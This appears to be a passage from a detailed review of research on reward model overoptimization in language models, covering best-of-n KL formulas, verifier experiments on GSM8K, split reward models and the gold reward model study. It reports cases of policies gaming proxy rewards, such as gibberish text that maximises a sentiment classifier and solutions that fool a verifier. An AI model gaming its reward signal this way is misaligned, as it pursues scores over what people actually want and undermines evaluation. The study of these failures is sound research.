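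Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the initial policy and reweighting them by the exponential term. They plotted reward against KL divergence, with the estimated optimum as a curve and the trained policies as points below it. After two million episodes, the length of their main runs, the policies were well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The plot shows how far a policy has moved and how much reward it has gained for that distance, which a training curve does not separate.

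The plot shows the estimated optimum only up to a certain KL divergence. At high KL divergence, the optimal policy produces mostly continuations that the initial policy almost never produces, so no sample of practical size contains enough of them for an estimate. The trained policies reached higher KL divergences, and their reward kept rising, though the text became less natural.

Without any KL penalty, policies reached an average score of about +8.0, equivalent to the classifier assigning their text a 99.97% probability of being positive, but the text was gibberish. One policy gave three unrelated excerpts the same continuation, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Another policy, trained with an entropy bonus that rewards variety in the output, wrote more varied gibberish and also scored about +8.0. This suggests that variety alone does not keep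 text coherent and that the policy also needs to stay near ordinary language.

This failure differs from the one in the Atari games, where the true score fell because the agent exploited errors in a learned model of it. Here the classifier's score was the true reward by definition, and it rose almost to 1. Better labels or a larger reward model would not have helped, because a perfect copy of the classifier would have given the same gibberish the same score. The mistake was using a review classifier to define a good continuation. It had learned to sort reviews written by people, and that task did not require it to give a string of cheerful adverbs a low score.

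The gold reward never fell in this run, so the run was a complete success by the definition of overoptimization used in gold reward experiments. Any experiment that treats a model's score as the truth can miss the same kind of failure, including the later one by Gao and colleagues, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. If a policy finds text that the judge overrates, the gold curve will show an improvement.

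Even with the penalty in place, the classifier was a poor measure of what people wanted. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to choose "positive and happy" continuations, then compared a policy trained on 5,000 of those choices with one trained on the classifier. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time. Some of the other policy's continuations read like product reviews inserted into a novel ("I love that story. You should read it again."). The comparison gave the policy trained on human choices an advantage, because the same pool of labelers supplied its training data and judged the results.

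### Exact answers in grade-school mathematics

Mathematics problems offer a judge that is harder to fool. In October 2021, a year before Gao and colleagues' study, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with known answers. Schulman and Hilton co-wrote the paper, and its acknowledgments thank Gao for feedback.

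Their system used one language model, the generator, to write step-by-step solutions and another, the verifier, to estimate the probability that each solution was correct. To train the verifier, the researchers had the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled a solution correct if it ended in the right answer. At test time the system wrote many solutions to a new problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This is best-of-n sampling with a verifier in place of a reward model. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

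Cobbe and colleagues then varied n for the 6-billion-parameter system. Test accuracy rose until n reached 400, then began to fall. A search over 400 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5 nats, compared with 3.6 for the 100 they normally used. They wrote that the benefits of searching were "eventually outweighed by the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that for some problem, one in every thousand solutions is wrong but scores higher than any correct solution. The chance of drawing at least one of these is about 10% with 100 draws, 33% with 400, and 96% with 3,200. Meanwhile, extra draws stop helping once the system has found a correct solution that the verifier rates highly. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the rare solutions that the verifier scores highest are correct, and very little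 on its error rate on typical solutions.

Cobbe and colleagues didn't examine the winning solutions to test their explanation, but other results in the paper fit it. They found that a majority vote among the highest-ranked solutions did better than taking only the top one. The best vote included the top three to five of 100 solutions, and about the top 30 of 3,200. A vote among 30 keeps one wrong solution with an unusually high score from winning unless many others reach the same wrong answer. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse heuristics.

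Accuracy kept rising well past 100 solutions per problem, the number used to train the verifier, so the peak doesn't simply reflect the limit of its training data. The researchers plotted this curve for only one verifier size, so it is unknown whether a larger verifier would have moved the peak.

Checking answers was much faster in this experiment than in those with human judges, because a program can compare a number with an answer key almost instantly. The researchers could therefore test about a thousand problems at each value of n and see a small decline near the peak.

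Even so, a correct final answer doesn't always mean a good solution, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. Cobbe and colleagues show one such solution, which the verifier scored low. They considered the low score correct, although it counted as a mistake under the answer key. They also estimated that just under 2% of the problems were ambiguous or had errors. Both flaws affect every value of n, so neither seems likely to produce a peak at 400, but they limit how finely the answer key can measure quality. More importantly, most requests to an assistant have no answer key.

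### A judge trained on the other half of the data

In April 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, described a cheaper check for open-ended conversation. The researchers split their roughly 140,000 human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one, the train model, and scored the policies' responses with the other, the test model.

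The train and test models' scores should rise together if the policy is improving in ways that labelers would recognize, but only the train model's score should rise if the policy is exploiting accidents of the first half of the data. Bai and colleagues found that the two scores agreed closely for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies of various sizes showed a similar pattern when both reward models had 52 billion parameters.

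The researchers called this divergence overfitting, which is a suitable term because the test model is a held-out check on the reward model. The test model is more informative than held-out comparisons because it scores an optimized policy's responses, and so covers the unusual text that optimization produces. It also needs no further human labels, so it can track a policy throughout training. Nakano and colleagues had used a second reward model for WebGPT in much the same way.

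The two scores can diverge without quality falling, just as proxy and gold rewards can, so a developer who stopped at 150,000 samples might have stopped too early.

The test can also miss a decline, because the two reward models may share the same mistakes. The total error in the train model's score has two parts:

train score − human judgment = (train score − test score) + (test score − human judgment).

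The experiment measures only the first part. Suppose a policy has gained 3.0 points according to the train model and 2.6 according to the test model, but careful human judges would put the gain at 1.5. The experiment would show a gap of 0.4 points, although the train model overstated the gain by 1.5.

Bai and colleagues give good reasons to expect the two reward models to share mistakes. Their crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time and were not expected to check facts. The workers often preferred responses that included web links, even when the links didn't work. Splitting the comparisons at random puts this preference in both halves, so both reward models can learn it. A policy that invented links would then score higher on both, and the gain would appear robust in the experiment.

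Both models can also share a mistake that did not come from the labelers. When the researchers tested a 52-billion-parameter reward model on examples written by people, in all of its most confident errors it chose a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly favored an explanation of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors. The researchers suggested the model did badly because it had learned only from text written by language models. A second reward model trained on the same kind of text would have the same weakness, although they did not test this.

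This complicates the finding that larger reward models agree for longer. They may have learned better what makes a response good, or they may have learned the crowdworkers' habits more faithfully. The split-data experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't establish that a policy can safely train for longer against a larger reward model. However, each model saw only half of the available comparisons, and one trained on all of them might have been more robust than either.

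Scoring the policies with a reward model trained on different labelers or a different kind of text would have exposed more of these errors. The Atari researchers did not need another reward model because they used the game's score both to produce the labels and to evaluate the result, which made every error in their reward model visible. Conversation has no such score, so to get the same visibility, researchers would have to choose a model, have it label all the comparisons, and treat its judgments as the truth.

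## How the amount of optimization came to be measured

An overoptimization curve plots a judge's scores on the vertical axis against the amount of optimization each policy has undergone on the horizontal axis. Researchers need to measure that amount in units that let them compare one run with another. The settings they control directly don't work well for this. How much a training step changes the policy depends on the learning rate and batch size, and the rm3 runs had shown that the penalty coefficient is a poor measure too.

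Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019, when the KL divergence was mainly a term in the reward. Policies trained with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a KL divergence in advance and let the coefficient vary. At each step a controller worked out the relative error,

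e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

and multiplied the coefficient by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, e is 0.1 and the coefficient rises by 1%. At 15 nats the limit applies, and it rises by 2%. They aimed for 10 nats when training for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues plotted human preference against KL divergence in their graph for the reward model rm3. In an appendix footnote, they noted that KL divergence could serve as a "distance metric" and gave a formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. With this formula, researchers could plot best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same axis.

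### The best-of-n formula

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, researchers have to estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. For best-of-n, they need only n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation starts by giving each response a rank u, the share of the initial policy's responses to the same prompt that get a lower proxy score. A response with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. The rank of a single draw from the initial policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability density of its rank, n·u^(n−1).

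The initial policy's density is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a response with rank u. When n is 4, the best response becomes four times as likely, the median response half as likely, and a response at the tenth percentile 1/250 as likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

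The average of log u for a winner is the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log u from 0 to 1. Integrating by parts gives −1/n, and substituting this gives the formula.

The result does not depend on the proxy scores, so best-of-64 moves the policy equally far whether the reward model is excellent or merely prefers long answers.

OpenAI's April 2022 post, by Hilton and Gao, compares the formula with an intuitive estimate. Best-of-n is roughly like keeping the top 1/n of the response distribution, which would give log n nats. When n is large, the exact figure is almost one nat lower, because the best of the n responses falls in that top 1/n only about 63% of the time.

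The last column of this table gives the share of responses, starting from the highest-scoring, that someone would have to keep to reach the same KL divergence.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Equivalent top share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 16% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.0045% |

Once n is large, each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats to the KL divergence of best-of-n. To match the KL divergence of the three rm3 policies in Stiennon's appendix, best-of-n would need about 120, 33,000 and 485 million responses per prompt. Hilton and Gao called this slow growth the main limitation of best-of-n, because it restricts the method to small amounts of optimization.

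### When the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation assumes that two draws never tie. OpenAI's post includes this condition by requiring that the initial distribution have no point masses, meaning no single outcome with a probability above zero. Language models don't strictly meet this condition, because every response they can write has a positive probability. The same response can therefore appear twice among the n draws, and the second copy adds no new option.

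Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. Their simplest example is a model that can give only two answers, each half the time. Best-of-n returns the better answer unless all n draws produce the worse one. At n = 4 the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 64 the policy gives the better answer practically every time, so the true KL divergence has almost reached its ceiling of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.2.

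They also showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. The formula is therefore accurate when n²δ is much less than 1, and they point out that Hilton and Gao had assumed this without stating it. The bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats at n = 64 only if no response has a probability above about 1 in 80,000. At n = 60,000, no response can have a probability above about 1 in 70 billion for the same guarantee.

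Long answers will often satisfy this condition. If the tokens of a 48-token summary have an average probability of one half, the whole summary has a probability of about 4 in a quadrillion. Short factual answers won't satisfy it, and when Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a few prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", the formula's estimate was clearly too high by n = 20 for the prompts with the most predictable answers. They picked these prompts by hand to illustrate the problem, so the results don't show how common it is among ordinary requests.

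The guarantee is also conservative. When a model has L equally likely responses, the formula is close to the true value while n is well below L, but the true value levels off around n = L. For cases where the formula fails, Beirami and colleagues proposed an estimate that uses the probability of the response best-of-n returned. In their examples, this estimate was close to the exact value, though it can vary a lot between runs when a rare, high-scoring response appears in only some of them.

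An error of this kind places points too far to the right on published best-of-n curves, including those of Gao and colleagues. The true curves are at least as favorable to best-of-n as the published ones, since the policy reached each score with no more KL divergence than the graph shows. The error doesn't affect the scores or the value of n at which quality peaks, but it could affect coefficients fitted to a curve and distort a comparison with reinforcement learning, for which researchers estimate the KL divergence from samples.

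### A whole curve from one set of responses

The formula gives the horizontal position of each best-of-n point. The point's height is an estimate of the average true score of the responses that best-of-n selects. The straightforward way to estimate this is to draw n responses, keep the one with the highest proxy score, record its true score, and repeat. Nakano and colleagues called this "very wasteful" in an appendix to their WebGPT paper, because each estimate uses n responses that aren't reused for other values of n.

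Their alternative draws N responses to a question once, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and considers every possible group of n among them. There is no need to go through the groups one at a time. Sort the responses by proxy score from worst to best, and call the true score of the i-th response g(i). That response wins a group only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such groups out of C(N, n) in total, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is therefore

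average true score for best-of-n = Σ g(i) · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed over i from n to N.

When N = 4 and n = 2, the four responses form six pairs. Ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, the responses have the higher score in zero, one, two and three of those pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Suppose that the true scores, in the same order, are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, so the response with the highest proxy score is a poor one. The estimate for best-of-2 is (0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3)/6, or 0.53. For n = 1, every response has a weight of 1/4, which gives 0.45. For n = 3, the weights are 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/4, which also gives 0.45. For n = 4, the only group is the full set, and the estimate is 0.30. These four responses produce a small overoptimization curve that rises from 0.45 to 0.53 and then falls to 0.30.

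The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, because each group of n responses is a valid run of best-of-n. Averaging the results of many runs doesn't introduce bias, even when the runs share responses.

To produce one estimate for every n from 1 to 1,000, the straightforward method needs 500,500 responses to each question, while this method needs 1,000. It also makes the estimates for small n much more precise, because 64 responses contain nearly 500 trillion groups of 16. But these groups share members, so they carry far less information than the same number of separate runs.

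The estimates are least precise at the right-hand end of the curve. When n equals N, the estimate for each question depends on a single response, and only averaging over many questions can reduce the noise. Neighboring points also rely on many of the same responses, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, and a curve that looks smooth can still be too high or too low over a long stretch.

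Using human judges would have eliminated most of the savings, because they would have to give a true score to every response that receives any weight. At WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison, judging 64 answers to each of 100 questions would take over 1,000 hours. A reward model can score the answers automatically. Nakano and colleagues used their second reward model as the judge in these calculations, and Gao and colleagues later used the same estimator to get gold and proxy scores for every n up to their maximum.

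### Ten nats, and what a nat buys

Hilton and Gao combined these tools in OpenAI's post to quantify overoptimization. They started with a probability distribution over possible outcomes, such as question-and-answer pairs. Optimizing the proxy produces a new distribution, which they described by its average true objective value and its KL divergence from the original distribution. For best-of-n, researchers can estimate both quantities from samples of the original distribution, without training a policy.

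Their real-life example was a graph of best-of-n performance for the 175-billion-parameter version of WebGPT. They noted that even best-of-4, which is only 0.64 nats by the formula, had significantly improved performance as measured by human preferences.

The post is also the source of the rule of thumb that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. The rule came from OpenAI's experience in settings such as summarization, and Hilton and Gao hoped that better reward models and better reinforcement learning would raise the figure considerably.

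The published results fit the rule only loosely. Stiennon's main summarization policies had gone well past 10 nats and still beat the reference summaries. The WebGPT researchers had deliberately stopped training early, so their stopping points reflect caution as well as any limit. In Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic, the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so it could still have been far above 10. Their penalty coefficient was only 0.001, so even 100 nats would have lowered a policy's reward by just 0.1 points, and they suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

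Response length also matters, because the KL divergence of a response is summed over its tokens. Ten nats is about 0.2 nats per token in a 48-token summary but only 0.02 in a 500-token answer, which is a much smaller change in how the model writes each word. A KL limit found on short summaries may therefore not apply to long conversations, even with an equally good reward model.

Hilton and Gao added that "not all nats are equal". They had found that best-of-n used KL divergence more efficiently than reinforcement learning at small KL budgets, although it needs more computation at large KL divergences.

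Some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, as Gao and colleagues pointed out. Suppose that the initial policy begins one response in a thousand with "Certainly!" and that training makes it begin every response this way. That change alone adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 produces, though the rest of each answer may be no better or worse than before. Gao and colleagues also noted that small, targeted changes can alter a policy's behavior substantially. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n. They concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

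### Why researchers took the square root

In the same month as OpenAI's post, Bai and colleagues reported that the reward model's score in their training runs was roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence. The relation was clearest for policies trained against their 52-billion-parameter reward models. Policies of different sizes, trained and evaluated with the same reward models, gave roughly parallel lines.

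They explained this by considering a small change to the initial policy. The KL divergence is zero at the initial policy and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there. A smooth function is flat at its minimum, and for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. There is no reason to expect reward to be flat at the same point, because nobody has yet optimized the initial policy for it. A small change in a good direction should therefore raise reward in proportion to the size of the change, and so in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

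For example, a policy might have two possible responses, one worth 1 point and the other 0, and initially write each half the time. Raising the better response's probability from 50% to 60% increases the average score by 0.1 points and gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the initial policy. Raising it to 70% increases the score by 0.2 points and gives a divergence of 0.082 nats. Doubling the gain therefore roughly quadruples the KL divergence and doubles its square root, from 0.14 to 0.29. At 90%, the gain is 0.4 points and the square root is 0.61, only slightly more than the 0.57 that a straight line would predict.

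Bai and colleagues concluded that most of their training probably stayed in the region where this small-change approximation holds, even though the policy moved tens of nats from its starting point. At that distance, a typical response has become billions of times as likely. One possible explanation is that a long response accumulates a large KL divergence from many small shifts in individual tokens, each still within the range where the approximation works. If every token contributes a similar small shift, the total reward still grows with the square root of the total KL divergence.

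The relation also appears to hold for best-of-n. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Stiennon's results, and a simple calculation is consistent with it. If proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 4 draws averages 1.03 above the mean, the best of 64 averages 2.34, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. Dividing these by the values of d in the table gives nearly constant ratios of 1.29, 1.32 and 1.33.

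Bai and colleagues conjectured that the pattern could have several uses. If the lines are parallel, a developer could train a small policy, measure the slope, and add the expected gain to a larger model's starting score to predict how the larger policy would do. The straight section might also mark where training only makes existing behavior more frequent, before it teaches anything new. More boldly, they guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward attainable at a given KL divergence, which later mathematical work examined.

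Gao and colleagues cited this analysis when they chose d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the variable for their formulas. Plotted against the KL divergence itself, a reward that grows with the square root starts with an infinitely steep slope and then flattens, even if the reward model has no flaws. A reader could mistake this flattening for early overoptimization. Plotted against d, the same reward is a straight line from the origin, so any bend in the gold reward is easier to interpret.

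Bai and colleagues' line describes only the proxy reward, and their own graphs gave reason to be cautious about relying on it. In one set of runs, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, then scored the results with a 52-billion-parameter reward model. The policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly under the larger one. This experiment already compared a small proxy with a large judge and plotted the results against the square root of the KL divergence, although the judge was itself trained on human comparisons.

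## The gold reward model experiment and why it was built

Gao and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured overoptimization carefully because human labels are expensive. WebGPT's labelers would have needed over 1,300 hours to produce even one curve with ten data points, just precise enough to show a five-point drop, and fitting formulas requires many curves measured more precisely.

They didn't quantify the cost, but a rough calculation illustrates the scale. If people prefer a policy's responses about half the time, the standard error of the measured rate after N comparisons is √(0.25/N), so reducing it to one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. The difference between two such measurements has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a fall of about three points would be just detectable.

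A curve with ten points at this precision would take 25,000 comparisons, more than the 21,500 that Nakano and colleagues collected for the whole WebGPT project. That curve would describe only one reward model. Ten curves, enough to begin studying the effects of model size and training data, would take 250,000 comparisons, nearly four times the 64,832 in the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released. At WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison, the labeling would take about 42,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 20 people.

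### A reward model in place of the labelers

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. The researchers used it in place of human labelers, both to label training data and to evaluate the results. They used its scores to pick the better response in each training pair, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. After optimizing a policy against a proxy, they scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

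The prompts also came from InstructGPT and covered a broad range of written instructions, so the task was closer to a general assistant's work than summarizing Reddit posts was. Each policy started as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned with two passes through InstructGPT's human demonstrations. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and a few used one with 6 billion parameters to test whether policy size mattered.

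The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because labels were cheap, Gao and colleagues could vary one thing at a time. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons when studying reward model size. They kept the proxy at 12 million parameters when studying the amount of data, though for best-of-n they also tried every combination of size and data. Earlier experiments had often changed several things together. For example, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had scaled the policy and the reward model together in the runs that Gao and colleagues compared with their own.

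The proxies spanned a thousandfold range of sizes, which is useful for finding a trend, but the largest was only half the size of the reward model OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. Applying the results to a reward model of that size or larger therefore means extrapolating. The researchers couldn't simply train bigger proxies, because the experiment needs a gold model that is clearly better than the proxies. In the version published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2023, Gao and colleagues added that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Aouad and colleagues later used a larger size gap, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of at most 4 billion parameters.

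At the small end of the range, Gao and colleagues trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters but excluded them from the analysis because their accuracy was close to chance and they were "off-trend". The first reason is good, because a reward model that has learned almost nothing gives the policy nothing to optimize. The second is weaker, because smooth trends with size are among the study's main claims. The researchers disclosed the exclusion and plotted the two models' losses in an appendix, so readers can see where the trend stops. The trend describes reward models large enough to have learned the task.

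### Labels without disagreement

The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons between pairs of policy responses to the same prompt. They held back 10,000 to test the proxies and trained them on the rest. They then kept each proxy fixed, as in Stiennon's experiment with rm3, rather than retraining it on new labels.

Gao and colleagues labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one in every pair. They had also tried sampling the labels from the probabilities implied by the gold scores, but the results were noisier. If two responses are 0.4 points apart, for example, the scores imply a 60% chance that a labeler would choose the higher-scoring one, so sampling would label the lower-scoring one as better in about 40% of such pairs.

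Human labels are much more like sampled labels. Even the researchers on Stiennon's project agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The proxies in the gold model experiment learned from far more consistent labels than any group of people would supply, so 90,000 of these comparisons are probably worth more than 90,000 human ones. The study's data amounts are therefore useful for comparing proxies, but a developer can't use them to decide how many human labels to buy.

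Like the Atari oracle's choices, deterministic labels don't show how close each decision was. A proxy trained on them tends to become overconfident, and the researchers had to correct for this before comparing its scores with the gold model's.

### Putting proxy and gold scores on one scale

After the experiments had finished, the researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. They later decided that the rescaling was unnecessary but left it in. The rescaling makes gold scores harder to convert into a win percentage, which had been easy with Stiennon's graph.

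The third adjustment, recalibration, corrected the proxies' overconfidence. If the gold model scores one response a point above another, that implies a 73% chance that a labeler would prefer it. A proxy trained on deterministic labels might put the two responses three points apart, which implies 95%. The researchers multiplied all of a proxy's scores by a single number, chosen to make its predictions match the gold model's probabilities as closely as possible on a validation set. In this example, the number would be about one third.

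Without this step, a proxy could appear to overstate a policy's improvement threefold only because its units were different, and readers could mistake the gap between the two curves for a sign that the policy was exploiting the proxy.

Recalibration can't change the results of best-of-n, which depend only on the order of the scores. The researchers thought it probably made no difference to reinforcement learning either, since Adam, the optimizer they used to update the policy, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. This argument is weaker when the reward includes a KL penalty, because tripling the proxy's scores would make the penalty count for a third as much relative to the scores.

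### How far they optimized

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues first drew up to 1,000 responses per prompt and later up to 60,000. The larger sample took them to about 10 nats, the point where OpenAI had typically seen reinforcement learning begin to do harm. Scoring that many responses is practical only with an automated judge, since even 100 prompts would produce 6 million.

An appendix lists the answers that best-of-n selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 12-million-parameter proxy.

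| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
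| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while the gold score fluctuates. Gao and colleagues included the example partly to warn that individual questions don't follow the clean trend seen in the average over many questions. The sponge is the answer to the riddle, but the pothole counts as the better answer in this experiment because the gold model's scores are correct by definition and it scored the pothole slightly higher.

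When a reader of the paper's online announcement asked whether heavy optimization had noticeably changed the responses, Gao and colleagues pointed to this appendix and said they hadn't done much qualitative analysis. Stiennon and colleagues had printed eight summaries from their most heavily optimized policy, so readers could see what had gone wrong. The gold model experiment produced far more measurements but much less evidence of what the bad responses looked like.

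The researchers left the KL penalty out of their main reinforcement learning runs because it had widened the gap between proxy and gold scores in their tests. Removing it also meant one fewer setting to choose and let the policy train well past its best point, which was necessary for studying the decline. The drawback is that the main curves describe a different procedure from the one used in OpenAI's earlier projects, which all included the penalty.

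PPO limits each policy update even when the penalty is zero. In these runs the clipping parameter was 0.2, so within one round of updates the policy gains nothing further from a change once an action is more than 20% more or less likely than before. Like the penalty, this limit slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues said they didn't know why clipping seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

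The researchers left most of PPO's settings at their defaults, which avoided a compute-intensive search and kept them from tuning the algorithm to produce neat curves. However, every reinforcement learning curve in the study depends on roughly one configuration, and they acknowledged that other settings might produce different trends. This is less of a problem for the best-of-n results, since best-of-n needs no such tuning.

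### Where the design came from

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's prompts, demonstrations and reward model. They also used Stiennon's formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, Nakano's estimator for the average score of best-of-n, and the square-root scale from Bai and colleagues. They cited work on scaling laws for language models, which uses simple formulas to predict how performance changes with size. They thanked Jared Kaplan, who led a well-known 2020 paper on these scaling laws, among others, for discussion and feedback.

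WebGPT is the closest documented predecessor of the gold reward model experiment. Hilton and Schulman were two of the four researchers who jointly led the project, and Nakano and colleagues thanked Gao in their acknowledgments for "working on future directions". WebGPT had already used a second, "validation" reward model to score its scaling experiments because human evaluations "can be noisy and expensive". But both of its reward models were trained on human labels, so when they disagreed, either could be wrong. Gao and colleagues used the gold reward model to label the proxy's training data as well as to score the results, so they could count every disagreement as the proxy's error.

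Hilton and Gao had described the idea in general terms six months earlier in a post for OpenAI. They chose a setting "in which we have access to the true objective" because it was "particularly clean to analyze". The gold model provided that access for a realistic language task.

The link to earlier simulated judges is less certain. The gold model paper cites Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues, whose Atari experiments used a program as the judge, but it cites them as examples of learning from human feedback, not for their simulated labels. The mock labeler in the sentiment task of Ziegler and colleagues is a closer match, because it labeled a language model's responses by the same deterministic rule, but neither the October 2022 version of the gold model paper nor the ICML version cites Ziegler's paper.

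The idea could have reached the authors indirectly. Stiennon and colleagues described their method as similar to Ziegler's, and six of the nine had also worked on Ziegler's paper. One of the six, Jeff Wu, also worked on WebGPT and is thanked in the gold model paper. Jan Leike, a co-author of both Atari papers, is thanked there too. The authors therefore probably knew about the earlier simulated judges, but this doesn't establish that they took the design from them. Choosing the higher-scoring response is the obvious rule once responses have scores, and Ziegler and colleagues had used their judge for a different purpose, to find out how many labels a reward model needs.

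### What the authors hoped to learn

Gao also announced the paper on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, discussion sites where many AI safety researchers post. One reader asked why the study measured optimization by KL divergence rather than by model size and the number of training episodes. Gao and colleagues replied that they had mostly followed earlier work on reinforcement learning. Counting episodes also wouldn't have worked for best-of-n, which involves no training.

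Their second reason was that KL divergence puts "a hard constraint" on how much the policy's logits can change. Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token. The constraint is looser than this suggests, because training can make a one-in-a-million token a thousand times rarer, which changes its logit a lot, with almost no effect on the KL divergence. KL divergence is better at limiting how much more often the policy produces text that used to be rare. Those increases matter more here because they can lead the policy to produce kinds of text that had few examples in the proxy's training data.

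In the paper's introduction, Gao and colleagues described a practical aim, to predict how far developers can safely optimize against a learned model, and a theoretical one, to help researchers develop models of Goodhart's law for neural networks. They thought the theoretical work could be critical for avoiding "dangerous misalignment" of future AI systems. In the ICML version, they changed "dangerous" to "catastrophic".

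Gao and colleagues hoped the paper would lead to more work "bridging conceptual and empirical alignment research". In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant had sorted the ways a measure can fail under Goodhart's law into four types, and in 2020 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had produced overoptimization curves very similar to the paper's in toy environments. Gao and colleagues could now compare this conceptual work with measurements from language models.

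Gao's forum announcement, posted under the username leogao, was also a recruitment notice for people interested in combining theory and experiment. It listed two problems besides Goodhart's law that the team wanted to study through experiments on large language models: inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a system's own goals match the objective used to train it, and eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check.

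The experiment left out the gap between labels and human intent, which Gao wrote "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. In the same post, Gao reported that simple formulas described the remaining part "surprisingly well" and suggested that there might be deeper theoretical reasons for this.

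## The fitted curves and how well they predict

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to their best-of-n curves and another to their reinforcement learning curves. Both give the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

Each curve has its own α and β, which depend on the proxy's size and the number of comparisons it was trained on. Neither formula has a constant term, because the curves start at the origin.

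The part in parentheses is the gold reward gained per unit of d. For best-of-n, it starts at α and falls by β with every unit of d. For reinforcement learning, it falls by about 0.69β each time d doubles, so it drops quickly at first and then more slowly. β determines how far the gold reward bends away from the straight line R = αd, which both formulas would reduce to if β were zero and which is the shape Bai and colleagues had found for the proxy reward.

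### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d* = α/(2β), with a peak height of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β·log d, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak height of β·d*.

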